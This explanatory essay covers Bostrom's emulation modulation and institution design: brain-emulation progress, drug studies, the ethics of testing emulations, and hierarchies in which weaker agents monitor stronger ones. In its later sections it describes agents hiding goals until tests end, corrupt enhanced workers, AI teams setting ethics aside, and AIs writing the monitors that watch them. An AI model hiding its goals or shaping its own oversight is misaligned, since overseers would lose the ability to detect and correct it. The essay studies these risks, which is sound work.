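# Emulation modulation and institution design: two of Nick Bostrom's methods for giving a superintelligence its values

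## The value-loading problem and why copied brains change it

Emulation modulation and institution design are two proposed ways of giving a superintelligent machine the values its makers intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described both in Chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. Emulation modulation starts with a copy of a human brain running as software and adjusts its inherited motives, for instance with digital equivalents of drugs. Institution design builds one system out of many agents and shapes the behavior of the whole by choosing who oversees whom. Bostrom covers the two methods in six pages (201 to 206), after spending most of the preceding part of the chapter on the value-loading problem they are meant to address.

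### Getting a goal into a machine

Bostrom's value-loading problem is how to get intended values into an artificial agent so that it pursues them as final goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else.

Suppose a programmer wants a machine to make people happy. In the framework on pages 185 to 187, the programmer needs a utility function U, a rule that gives every possible world w a number, with higher numbers for worlds that contain more happiness. For each action a, the machine computes the sum of P(w | a) × U(w) over all possible worlds, where P(w | a) is the probability of world w if the machine takes action a. It picks the action with the highest sum, or as near to that as its computing power allows. U is hard to write. There are far too many possible worlds to score one by one, so U has to be a formula, and no programming language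 has "happiness" built in. Defining happiness through other human concepts, such as enjoyment or fulfillment, doesn't solve the problem, because the definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operations and memory addresses. A slightly wrong definition could also be very bad. On page 140 Bostrom imagines a machine that fills the universe with whatever minimal circuitry meets its definition of pleasure, with no guarantee that any of it feels pleasure.

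Timing makes this harder. A machine too simple to have the concept of happiness cannot hold it as a goal, and by the time the machine is clever enough, it may already be pursuing something else. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist having that goal replaced.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks Bostrom exaggerates the problem. In a review quoted at length in *Superintelligence 20*, a post from an online reading group on the book, Davis argues that understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. A machine skilled at manipulating people would need that understanding anyway, and he sees no great technical obstacle between understanding morality and following it. He suggests naming a set of admirable dead people and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. His claim about understanding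 has held up well, since language models now discuss happiness and fairness fluently, though nobody defined either in code. But a machine could understand morality without being motivated to follow it, just as a con artist understands honesty. Davis's instruction works if the machine already wants to follow instructions as their author meant them, and getting a machine to want that is the value-loading problem again.

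Chapter 9 of the book divides safety methods into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Capability control might, for example, cut the system off from networks or shut it down when it tries something forbidden. Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure, because people will have to master motivation selection unless they keep a superintelligence confined forever. Augmentation, one kind of motivation selection, starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent, so nobody has to write its goals.

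Bostrom's Table 12 (pages 207 and 208) lists eight value-loading techniques. Six mainly concern AI built from scratch: explicit representation (writing the goal out in code), evolutionary selection (repeatedly varying programs and keeping those that pass a test), reinforcement learning (training by reward), value accretion (letting a machine acquire values from experience, as people do), motivational scaffolding (starting it on provisional goals and replacing them later), and value learning (having it work out from evidence what its makers value). Bostrom has little hope for evolutionary selection or reinforcement learning, thinks explicit representation might work for machines with very modest goals, and leaves the other three open. The last two techniques are emulation modulation and institution design. He calls it an open question whether the adjustments in emulation modulation could be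 precise enough to keep an emulation safe as it becomes superintelligent, and he considers institution design worth exploring further.

### What a copied brain brings with it

A whole brain emulation, or emulation, is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. Chapter 2 describes three steps for making one. First, technicians preserve a brain, probably after death, cut it into thin slices and image them. A computer then traces the neurons through the images to build a three-dimensional wiring map, and combines the map with a library of models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a powerful enough computer runs the result. If everything works, the software has the original person's memories and personality, and it can live in a virtual environment or act through a robot. Engineers can do this without knowing how the brain thinks,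 as long as they know how its small components behave and copy enough of them correctly.

This reverses the value-loading problem. An AI built from scratch begins without human values, but in Bostrom's picture its programmers can inspect and rewrite the parts. An emulation begins with a full set of human values, including the unspoken grasp of happiness that the programmer could not write down. What its makers may lack is any idea where in the software those values are. They copied the brain without having to understand it, so methods that need fine control over algorithms and architecture do not apply, as Bostrom notes on page 201. Augmentation does apply, because there is a human being's motivation to start from. It does not apply to AI built from scratch, which has no acceptable motives to preserve. (The contrast on the side of control is weaker than it sounds. Bostrom himself remarks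 in Chapter 9 that some neural networks are opaque to their programmers.)

The size of this advantage depends on the quality of the copy. Bostrom (p. 33) distinguishes a high-fidelity emulation, which keeps the person's knowledge, skills and values, from a distorted one, which can do most of the same intellectual work but has partly non-human dispositions. A third kind, the generic emulation, is like an infant: it lacks the adult's memories and skills but can learn. Bostrom expects the first emulations to fall short of high fidelity. The distorted kind is the difficult one for augmentation, because it could pass every test of competence even if copying had changed the person's motives, which were the whole reason for preferring this route.

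Even a perfect copy of a brain might not keep its original motivations. Human motivation is complicated and poorly understood, and Bostrom doubts on page 142 that anyone could guarantee it would survive a large increase in intelligence. A participant in *Superintelligence 14*, an earlier discussion in the same reading group, pointed out that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically and that new abilities might unsettle an emulation in a similar way. The participant would rather augment an engineered AI after years of testing, because its values would be traceable. The point about traceability is fair, but it assumes that somebody has already solved value loading for the engineered AI.

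Unlike simpler software, a faithful emulation of a person would be a strong candidate for moral status, meaning that its interests would count morally for its own sake. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for serious wrongs done to minds inside a computer. His example on page 126 is a superintelligence that creates trillions of conscious simulations of people to study human psychology and destroys them once it has learned enough. Both methods risk mind crime, because emulation modulation involves experimenting on the motives of digital minds and institution design involves policing those minds.

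Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In what he calls a multipolar outcome, several powers remain after machine superintelligence arrives, and none controls the rest. If a badly motivated system became a singleton, nobody outside it could correct the mistake. In a multipolar outcome, rivals could push back against such a system, but competitors might also skip precautions to save money.

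Parts of both methods are older than Bostrom's book. In 2007 Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain of AIs in which each checks a somewhat more capable one. In a 2010 paper on emulations, Carl Shulman considered superorganisms, groups of emulations committed to a common goal and ready to sacrifice individual members for it. Bostrom cites both in an endnote to his discussion of institution design. In a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon made a case for developing emulation first.

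### How far brain emulation has come

All of this presupposes a technology that does not exist for humans and exists only in part for other animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the person would recall the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters for motives because a program that behaves like a kind person in familiar situations offers little assurance about how it will behave in extremely unfamiliar ones, such as becoming superintelligent.

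The table gives the position in September 2025, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it.

| Animal | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* (300 neurons) | About ten, from separate animals | Basic movement, including a zigzag path toward an attractive chemical |
| Larval zebrafish (about 100,000 neurons) | Images of the whole brain; error-checking unfinished | Holding position when the surroundings seem to move |
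| Adult fruit fly (about 140,000 neurons in the brain) | Complete for the female brain and the male central nervous system | Responses in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimeter of visual cortex | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About one cubic millimeter of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | No behavior; human-scale runs only test feasibility |

A map of the worm's wiring has not been enough to reproduce its behavior. Biologists published the first map in 1986. Nearly forty years later, BAAIWorm, one of the most complete models, covers 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces one style of movement. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that partly explains why. Researchers used light to activate individual neurons and measured the effect on others, for 23,433 pairs. Signals often failed to follow the paths that the map predicted,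 because neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses. No worm model yet accounts for neuropeptides, small molecules that carry some of these signals.

Work on the fly has advanced fastest since then. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a software replica of 139,255 fly neurons driving a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica cannot form memories because it has no plasticity, meaning no rules by which experience changes the connections between neurons. Later in the year the research campus HHMI Janelia released its map of the male fly's central nervous system, and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations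 with available source code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. Computing power is not the obstacle, since *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a fly map of about 166,700 neurons on a single chip.

*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) is the best warning against reading too much into lifelike movement. The team connected a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a real fly, but the realism came from training, and the hybrid was biologically meaningless, as its makers readily acknowledge. Models without training are therefore better evidence that the wiring itself produces the behavior, and *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports some success with one. *The cyborg fly* (2026) found a limit,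 though. Reflexes survived a change to engineered actuators, but coordination needed stand-ins.

Almost all the data needed to emulate a human brain is still missing. In the human sample in the table, researchers had fully checked 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain at synaptic resolution would take up at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes. Besides a map of the connections, modelers would need the strength and timing of each one. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a living mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so modelers would have to infer function from structure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

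The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, largely thanks to AI that traces neurons automatically. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, puts a digital twin based on a primate's wiring at a ten-year horizon. A Stanford initiative aims to build a digital twin of the human brain, trained on data collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether this is feasible or useful. Even if it worked, a model that learned only to match such data would count as a simulation by the definition above. In 2014, Bostrom cited an estimate that the necessary technology might be ready around the middle of the century, with wide uncertainty. AI tools could bring that date forward, but the fly results alone are weak evidence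 that they will.

Current models still largely leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signaling through which substances such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond. This gap matters for emulation modulation because many psychoactive drugs act on those systems. A digital drug would need a working copy of them, and even the best fly and worm models do not yet have one.

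## Changing an emulation's motives with digital drugs

If a future emulation includes working copies of the brain's chemical signaling systems, its makers could try to change its motives by simulating the effects of drugs. Bostrom discusses this idea in a single paragraph (p. 201), as an addition to augmentation. He points out that drugs can already change people's values and motivations to a limited extent, and he thinks future drugs may have more specific and predictable effects.

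### Trying a drug on copies

A psychoactive drug changes how brain cells communicate. Some drugs imitate a natural signaling chemical, some block its receptors, and others make cells release more of it. In an emulation, a programmer can imitate a drug by changing the numbers that represent, say, how strongly one type of receptor responds to serotonin. The programmer then runs the emulation and watches what it does, keeping the change if the result is good and otherwise going back to a copy saved beforehand.

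Bostrom thinks running the brain as software would help because controlled experiments would be easier and every part of the brain would be directly accessible. A pill reaches receptors all over the brain, including ones unrelated to its purpose, whereas a programmer could change only the receptors in one small region.

If an emulation's makers wanted her to be less vengeful, they could save her state and start four copies, leaving one unchanged and making a certain receptor 5, 10 or 20 percent more sensitive in the others. Each copy would go to an identical virtual office, where a colleague takes credit for her work, and would later get a chance to harm that colleague unnoticed. If the unchanged copy took the chance and the 10 percent copy didn't, the dose made the difference, because everything else was the same. (If the software uses random numbers, the makers would have to give every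 copy the same ones or run many copies at each dose.) They would also want to know whether the treated copy still does her job well and stands up for herself.

Human trials need many more subjects, because researchers have to separate the drug's effect from the differences between people. MDMA, for example, changes one measure of empathy by about 0.29 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, a trial with separate drug and placebo groups would need nearly 190 people in each. Two copies of an emulation might be enough, but they would show the effect only for one person in one situation. The makers would also want to know how the same dose would affect the emulation once she is far more intelligent, which they can't test until then.

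Makers who can change any part of an emulated brain but don't know which part to change would have to search by trial and error. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the others. In the same way, experimenters could alter the software "to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery, genetic changes, and other interventions." Shulman expects such alterations to leave the subjects "cognitively impaired or mentally ill in most cases," and considers the ability to delete failures essential. Some successful alterations might work only on the person they were discovered in.

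That passage is mostly about productivity, but Shulman thinks the same methods could produce emulations with trusted motives. Experimenters would put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly.

### What real drugs do to empathy and trust

As evidence that drugs can alter motives, Bostrom writes in an endnote that MDMA (ecstasy) may temporarily increase empathy and the hormone oxytocin may temporarily increase trust (p. 294, note 29). He adds that the effects seem to vary and depend on context. Later research has supported that warning and cast particular doubt on the oxytocin example.

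The claim about oxytocin goes back to a 2005 experiment by the economist Ernst Fehr's team. Participants played a trust game, in which they decided how much money to hand to a stranger who might return some of it. Those who had inhaled oxytocin handed over more. Other researchers then had trouble getting the same result. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to replicate a related experiment, which measured trust by how securely people closed an envelope containing confidential information about themselves. The results ruled out a large effect but not a small one.

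Fehr then joined Carolyn Declerck and others in a much bigger test, published in 2020, for which they registered their hypothesis before collecting data. As they explain in *Oxytocin and Trust*, they gave 677 men in Germany and Belgium a nasal spray, which contained 24 international units of oxytocin for half of them and salt water for the other half. Some of the men had sat at a table where they could see one another, and the team expected oxytocin to work better on men with minimal social contact. Oxytocin did not raise trust in general. The review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (2022) quotes the team's conclusion that the simple hypothesis "can no longer be endorsed."

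Oxytocin may still increase trust in men who start out with little of it. In August 2026 Fehr, Declerck and two colleagues published a study of 359 men who had scored low in trust on a questionnaire. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, those who received oxytocin entrusted about 15 percent more money than those who received a placebo. Adding men from a comparable earlier study brought the total to 578 and the increase to almost 17 percent. But Kroll and colleagues, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, found no sign that the drug's effect depends on a person's initial level of trust. They repeated the 2005 experiment with 211 participants and then added 321 from the 2020 study. Any overall effect in the combined data was too small for most laboratories to find worth studying. The 2026 study is better evidence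 about low-trusting men, because the team deliberately recruited them and so had far more of them to study. Even if its result holds, oxytocin apparently doesn't increase trust in most men.

MDMA has a better record. Peled-Avron, Aday and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic analysis of the acute effects of MDMA on empathy*, combined placebo-controlled trials in healthy volunteers. In four trials with 102 participants, people who had taken MDMA reported more concern for people shown in photographs. The difference was 0.288 standard deviations, which puts the average person on MDMA above about 61 percent of people on placebo. MDMA did not make participants better at working out what those people felt. In a larger set of comparisons with 294 participants, it made them worse at recognizing fear in faces. It also seemed to make them worse at recognizing anger, but those results varied widely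 between studies and showed signs of publication bias.

This is an awkward combination for anyone designing a kinder emulation, since a person who feels more concern but often misses fear in others could do harm while meaning well. Warmer feelings also may not lead to helpful actions. *The entactogen MDMA … disrupts helping behaviour* (2026) tested whether the drug would make rats more helpful to one another. The lowest dose had no effect, and doses of 5 and 10 milligrams per kilogram stopped the helping altogether. The researchers had reason to expect the opposite, because MDMA makes rats more sociable, though rats are a poor guide to human motives.

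The warm feeling isn't specific to MDMA. *Drug-induced social connection* (2023) reports that methamphetamine also made people feel more connected during a conversation. A drug's social effects also seem to depend on the setting, according to the review *Psychostimulants and social behaviors* (2024), and they may depend on a person's past. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which oxytocin increased donations among people with more adversity in childhood.

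Working in software could solve some of these problems, because experimenters could tune a dose to one person's brain, confine it to one region, and have as many participants as they needed. A more fundamental problem is that none of these studies measured final goals. Fehr suggests that oxytocin may strengthen the expectation that other people will cooperate. If so, the men who handed over more money had changed a belief, and their goals may have stayed the same. An emulation on such a drug might just be easier to cheat. The MDMA trials measured responses to a single dose, so they can't show whether anyone came to want different things for their own sake.

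### Whether a drug could be precise enough

Katja Grace, who led the online reading group on Bostrom's book, found it strange that Bostrom listed emulation modulation beside the other value-loading methods. Those methods are meant to prevent subtle errors, such as a machine pursuing a version of human happiness that people would reject on reflection. She doubted that a drug could turn a slightly wrong idea of happiness into the right one. If somebody could make such a drug, she argued, people would very likely already understand how to specify values in general, which would nearly solve the whole problem.

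Her point about precision seems right if the drug has to supply the values, but in augmentation it doesn't. The emulation already has an ordinary person's idea of happiness, and the makers need to keep that idea from deteriorating as her intelligence rises. If each increase made her a little more contemptuous of slower minds, a drug that reduced the contempt would be useful even if it taught her nothing about happiness. Her makers could compare her with a copy saved before the change, or ask unaltered copies to review her.

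The other half of Grace's argument is also open to question, because people can find a treatment that works without being able to explain why. The makers need to recognize better behavior when they see it, which is much easier than writing a formula for it. But they can recognize it only in the situations they thought to test. A drug chosen because it made an emulation gentle in a thousand virtual offices might have made her gentle in general, or only indifferent to what happens in offices.

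This more modest aim also assumes that human motives are good enough to start with and that an altered brain will mostly keep working. A participant in Grace's group doubted the second assumption, arguing that brains cope well with aging and minor injury because animals have always faced those problems, but no animal has ever had to cope with a programmer editing part of its mind.

Language models offer a loose comparison. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues altered traits such as sycophancy, malice and making up facts. They had a model answer questions, first with instructions to show a trait and then with instructions to avoid it, and computed the average difference in its internal activity. Adding that pattern while the model ran strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. The team also gave two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, further training.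 The further this moved a model along a trait's pattern, the more strongly the model tended to show that trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Movement along one trait's pattern also correlated with other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86, so the traits were far from independent. Subtracting a pattern from a model after training could also lower its score on a test of general knowledge.

So researchers got fairly good control of a trait without first solving the problem of specifying values, which counts somewhat against Grace. But the experiment didn't test emulation modulation, because a language model has no receptors and isn't a copy of anyone's brain. Chen's team also found each pattern by telling the model to act out the trait, and the same procedure on an emulation might find the brain activity of a decent person pretending to be cruel.

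### Experimenting on people in software

The main moral objection to digital drugs is that finding ones that work might take trial and error on subjects who are people or something very close. Bostrom expects ethical complications that a consent form could not entirely remove (p. 201). Regulation or conscience might slow the whole field, especially research on motives. Making an emulation think faster may take only better hardware, whereas studying its motives means experimenting on it. Emulations could therefore become dangerously intelligent before anyone had properly tested or adjusted their motives. Strict rules might also let less scrupulous teams and countries take the lead, but relaxing the rules would seriously harm digital minds. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, this favors a path that does not depend on digital human research subjects.

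He then argues on the other side that people are more likely to notice moral status in an emulation than in an alien kind of artificial mind (p. 202). Programmers routinely create simple learning agents and punish them for mistakes, and he asks how confident anyone can be that they will stop before such programs can really suffer. If an emulation of a woman begs the experimenters to stop, it is harder for them to miss that she might be suffering. But this helps only if they act on what they notice, and experimenters who can edit her motives can also stop her from begging.

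The neuroscientist and philosopher Anders Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, judges the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with the originals. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recommends assuming that an emulated animal may be as conscious as the real one, since there may never be proof or agreement either way. Experimenters could give it virtual painkillers or leave out its pain systems. This is of limited help in research on motives, because pain and fear are part of what motivates people, and a drug that works on an emulation without them may fail on one that has them. Painkillers also don't address the discarding of imperfect emulations, which Koene (2025), writing for a group that promotes brain emulation, counts among the field's key ethical issues.

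### The case of Emma

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) gives the most detailed argument about these harms. Bradley and Saad imagine a company called OpenMind that builds an emulation named Emma in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is an incoherent average of their brains. After the equivalent of several million years of trial and error, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. She needs about another million before she can think clearly.

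OpenMind then tests her values by letting her believe that she has escaped and giving her false opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. Some of the adjustments amount to emulation modulation, causing stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. She also becomes strongly averse to reflecting on her own values. By the time she goes on general sale, her copies have spent about ten billion subjective years in group tests.

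Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this story, which fall into four groups.

| Kind of wrong | The ten challenges | What OpenMind does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making and ending lives | Creation, destruction | Creates her for its own purposes and deletes many versions of her |
| Pain | Infliction of suffering | Stages betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive |
| Control of her mind | Deception, brainwashing, surveillance | Fakes her surroundings, erases her beliefs and monitors her thoughts |
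| Loss of freedom and standing | Exploitation, confinement, stunting, disenfranchisement | Makes her work unpaid, locks her in, limits her abilities and gives her no say |

OpenMind would have to avoid or justify every one of these and show that it had missed nothing. Emma's mind has such an unusual history that she might suffer in ways no human can imagine.

Bradley and Saad consider several defenses OpenMind might offer. One is that it could give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh her suffering. But benefiting someone doesn't generally cancel out a wrong done to them, and pleasure for later copies does nothing for the ones already deleted. Another defense is that less ethical rivals would otherwise win the race. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race they were using as an excuse.

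A more interesting defense is that OpenMind could make Emma want the treatment, but it would have to brainwash her to do so. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined a conscious spacecraft that joyfully dives into the sun because its makers gave it that desire. Unlike the spacecraft, Emma can't start out with such a desire, because nobody knows how to write it into her. Her consent would also be a product of brainwashing, and she could hardly be well informed, because the safety testing involves deceiving her.

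Doubt about whether software can be conscious doesn't justify OpenMind's tests either. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's below 1 percent, and they consider even 1 percent enough to require a justification. Weighted by that 1 percent chance, the ten billion years in her group tests would still count as a hundred million years.

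Emulation modulation need not be as bad as Emma's story, which Bradley and Saad say is not a prediction. A faithful copy of one well-chosen person would be spared the millions of years of confusion, and that person could at least agree to the experiments before the scan. The wrongs involving control of her mind are harder to avoid, because the method consists of changing motives and secretly checking the result. If Shulman is right about the failure rate, most of the altered copies would be damaged.

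Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning systems like Emma, and that developers should delay until they have resolved these problems. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible or recommend creating such systems and leaving them unaligned. Their most direct remedy is a global moratorium on emulations and deep learning systems more advanced than today's best, until there is a plan for both safety and ethical treatment. They admit that this may be unrealistic and offer four milder policies. Governments could ban designs that combine signs of consciousness with dangerous abilities, fund research on which systems have interests, and legally protect those that may. They could also tax mistreatment, at higher rates for systems that show more signs of moral status.

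Bostrom's worry about timing applies to the milder policies too. A tax on mistreatment would fall heavily on experiments with an emulation's motives but hardly at all on buying it a faster computer. Unless governments also limited how intelligent emulations could become, such a tax could result in well-treated emulations whose motives nobody had tested.

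## Building one system out of agents that check one another

If drugs can't keep an emulation's motives intact, the rules of a well-designed institution might still limit the harm. Bostrom observes that firms and states can act as agents in their own right, although they consist mostly of people (p. 202). An institution's behavior depends on what its members want and on how it divides power among them. A state under a strong dictator may act as if its will were the dictator's, while a democracy may act more on an average of its citizens' wishes. A state can even do what none of its citizens want. Bostrom imagines a totalitarian state that everybody hates but that survives because it stops people from organizing a revolt. Each citizen obeys because rebelling alone would leave them worse off.

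If a group can behave worse than its members want, perhaps a designer can also make one behave better than they want. Bostrom distinguishes institution design from social integration, a kind of capability control in which an agent behaves well because it lives among near-equals who can reward or punish it. Institution design happens inside a single system, so one project could use it without reforming the society around it.

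Experiments with language models support the premise that organization matters, though in these experiments it made the models' proposals less ethical. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared a single model with teams built from the same model. Both worked on business problems in which the profitable answer was often unethical, such as raising a regional bank's profits. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, and the single model averaged 0.72 while the teams averaged 0.38. Team members with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethics, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns. With a newer model, the gap nearly closed on the consulting problems but didn't shrink on a task that involved recommending news articles. The teams followed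 ordinary commercial designs and had no special safeguards, so the results don't count against Bostrom's proposal, but they do show that a group of well-behaved agents won't necessarily behave well.

### Upgrading a few members at a time

Bostrom finds institution design most plausible as an extra safeguard for augmentation (p. 203). Suppose a project has 1,000 well-motivated emulations and a software change that would make them more intelligent but might corrupt them. The project first applies the change to 20, and a panel drawn from the other 980 studies the results. If the panel is satisfied, the rest get the change and the project moves on to the next one. If the panel finds corruption, the 20 get no further enhancements and lose their say in important decisions. The project could also pause them, delete them, or restore them from copies saved before the change. The 20 might be cleverer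 than their colleagues, but Bostrom hopes that such a small minority could not seize power or spread its corruption.

The scheme is attractive because nobody has to judge a mind far more capable than their own. Each panel is only slightly less capable than the agents it examines. But the scheme's safety is limited by the accuracy of its tests, and the panel can try out a test only on existing minds before applying it to a more intelligent one. A fake invitation to join a conspiracy might expose a disloyal emulation of ordinary intelligence, but an enhanced one might realize the invitation is fake and decline. Smaller enhancements and longer trials would help, but they would slow progress.

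A study of AI judges suggests that a panel should mix different agents rather than use copies of one trusted person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had judges read debates between two AIs about little-known science and decide which side was right. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. AI judges weaker than the debaters mostly showed no comparable gain, and putting up to seven of them on a panel didn't significantly help. When the AI judges on a panel were all alike, a minority that started out right gave in more often than a minority that started out wrong. On mixed panels, the minority that started out wrong gave in more often. Judging a scientific claim is different from judging another agent's loyalty, but a panel of identical copies could easily abandon a correct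 suspicion in the same way.

Small errors can also add up. Bostrom worries that subtle flaws could slip through and become apparent only when the system reaches superintelligence. If the panel has an independent 1 percent chance of missing a flaw at each of 50 enhancements, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. With 100 steps of half the size and a 0.5 percent chance of a miss at each, the total is still about 39 percent. Smaller steps reduce the total only if the chance of a miss falls faster than the size of the step.

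Bostrom's remedy is to leave some of the original emulations unmodified and let them keep reviewing the others, with the power to reverse changes approved long ago (p. 204). This gives the project more chances to notice a flaw. However, the originals fall further behind with every enhancement, so their review becomes least reliable when the enhanced emulations are most dangerous.

### Weak supervisors over strong workers

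An agent that can plan can also hide its goals until an examination is over. Bostrom therefore suggests continuous testing through a permanent hierarchy, in which the agents at each level monitor somewhat more capable agents below them. A human sits at the top, with the most power and the least intelligence, like "a demented king who reigns over an incompetent court." In Bostrom's example, there is one police agent for every two workers, one special-police agent for every two police agents, and so on.

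History gives little reason to expect such an arrangement to last, but supervisors in software would have powers that no secret police has ever had, and Bostrom compares the result to a labor camp. A supervisor could record everything her subordinates say and do, while they would hear only what she chose to tell them. She could reward, punish, pause or delete them, or return them to an earlier state, at the press of a button. She could test in a simulated world whether they slacked off when they thought nobody was watching. She might also listen to their inner monologues and alter their emotions directly, which would be emulation modulation used for discipline.

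Shulman suggests a way to keep the police reliable as well. Every officer would be a copy of one trusted emulation. A fresh copy from the same saved state would replace each officer after a short period of work, before experience could change her loyalties. But the new officer would not remember what the old one had noticed, so a series of supervisors could miss a gradual change in a subordinate unless they kept good records.

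Some of these restrictions already exist in a much milder form. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a writing system in which one AI agent drafts a text, another checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. The software enforces this restriction, so the third agent can't break it as a human reviewer might. Of the documents it reviewed, the checking agent classified 52 percent as fabricated. Given an assignment it could complete only by making things up, the system moved over five rounds from attempting fabrication toward refusing and proposing alternatives. Waites presents these as observations from 474 tasks, not as a controlled experiment, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the restrictions.

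Armstrong's chain of AIs, in which each checks the next, also connects humans to a superintelligence through intermediate levels. As TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair explain in *AGI Chaining*, people check the first AI themselves because it is simple enough to understand. If any AI in the chain seems untrustworthy, the makers collect diagnostic information and start from scratch. If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, humanity is probably doomed. In a summary of the proposal in *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) has the top AI work out what would happen under a particular moral system, and leaves humans to decide whether they would accept the result. He thinks people are hopeless at predicting such consequences but good at judging them. In a seminar abstract, he describes this as reducing the hard problem of making an AI friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trusting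 it.

Armstrong's chain depends on every AI in it being honest, because one successful liar cuts the humans off from everything above it. Bostrom's hierarchy has many agents at most levels, and supervisors can inspect their subordinates, punish them and reverse what they do. It needs far more agents than the chain, but the total stays manageable. With 1,024 workers and one supervisor for every two subordinates, the hierarchy needs 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 supervisors, slightly less than 100 percent of the number of workers. For any ratio r of supervisors to subordinates below 1, the number of supervisors per worker is r + r² + r³ + …, which approaches r/(1 − r) as layers are added. This limit is 50 percent for r = 1/3 and 200 percent for r = 2/3. If each agent also needs only half as much computing power as each of those it supervises, supervision at r = 1/2 adds about 33 percent to the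 computing power the workers need.

More supervisors also mean more layers. A workforce of 1,024 would have about six layers of supervisors at r = 1/3, ten at r = 1/2 and seventeen at r = 2/3. A project could use the extra layers to narrow the gap in intelligence between neighboring layers. Bostrom thinks a project without strong immediate competition could spare the computing power, though it would also need time to build and test the controls.

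These figures assume that a supervisor watches only her direct subordinates. Bostrom leaves open how much further down she would have to look to know that they are supervising properly (p. 294, note 33). At r = 1/2 she has two direct subordinates, but she would have six agents to watch if she looked two layers down and fourteen if she looked three layers down. Agents further down are also more intelligent compared with her.

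The hardest case is when most of the superintelligent workers turn out to be corrupt and the humans try to undo many enhancements at once. Bostrom thinks a human society probably couldn't do this against the wishes of its most capable members, but he is less sure about software. Humans with root access, meaning full control of the computers, might restore the old versions without anyone's cooperation. That works only if the controls do what the humans think they do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that oversight becomes circular when AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that will later watch them. The review was about AI inside a company, but the humans in Bostrom's hierarchy would also be tempted to have the workers at the bottom write this software, because those workers would be the best programmers. Bostrom adds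 in a note that whoever rules the hierarchy might be corrupted by power.

The hierarchy spans both of Bostrom's kinds of safety method. He counts human control of the software supervisors as capability control, and the supervisors' control of other software agents as motivation selection, because the arrangement inside the system shapes what the system as a whole tends to do (note 34). The same button for reversing an agent can therefore belong to either kind, depending on whether a human or a software supervisor uses it. The whole system might pursue good goals even though some of its members don't share them, as long as the controls work.

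### How well weaker systems supervise stronger ones

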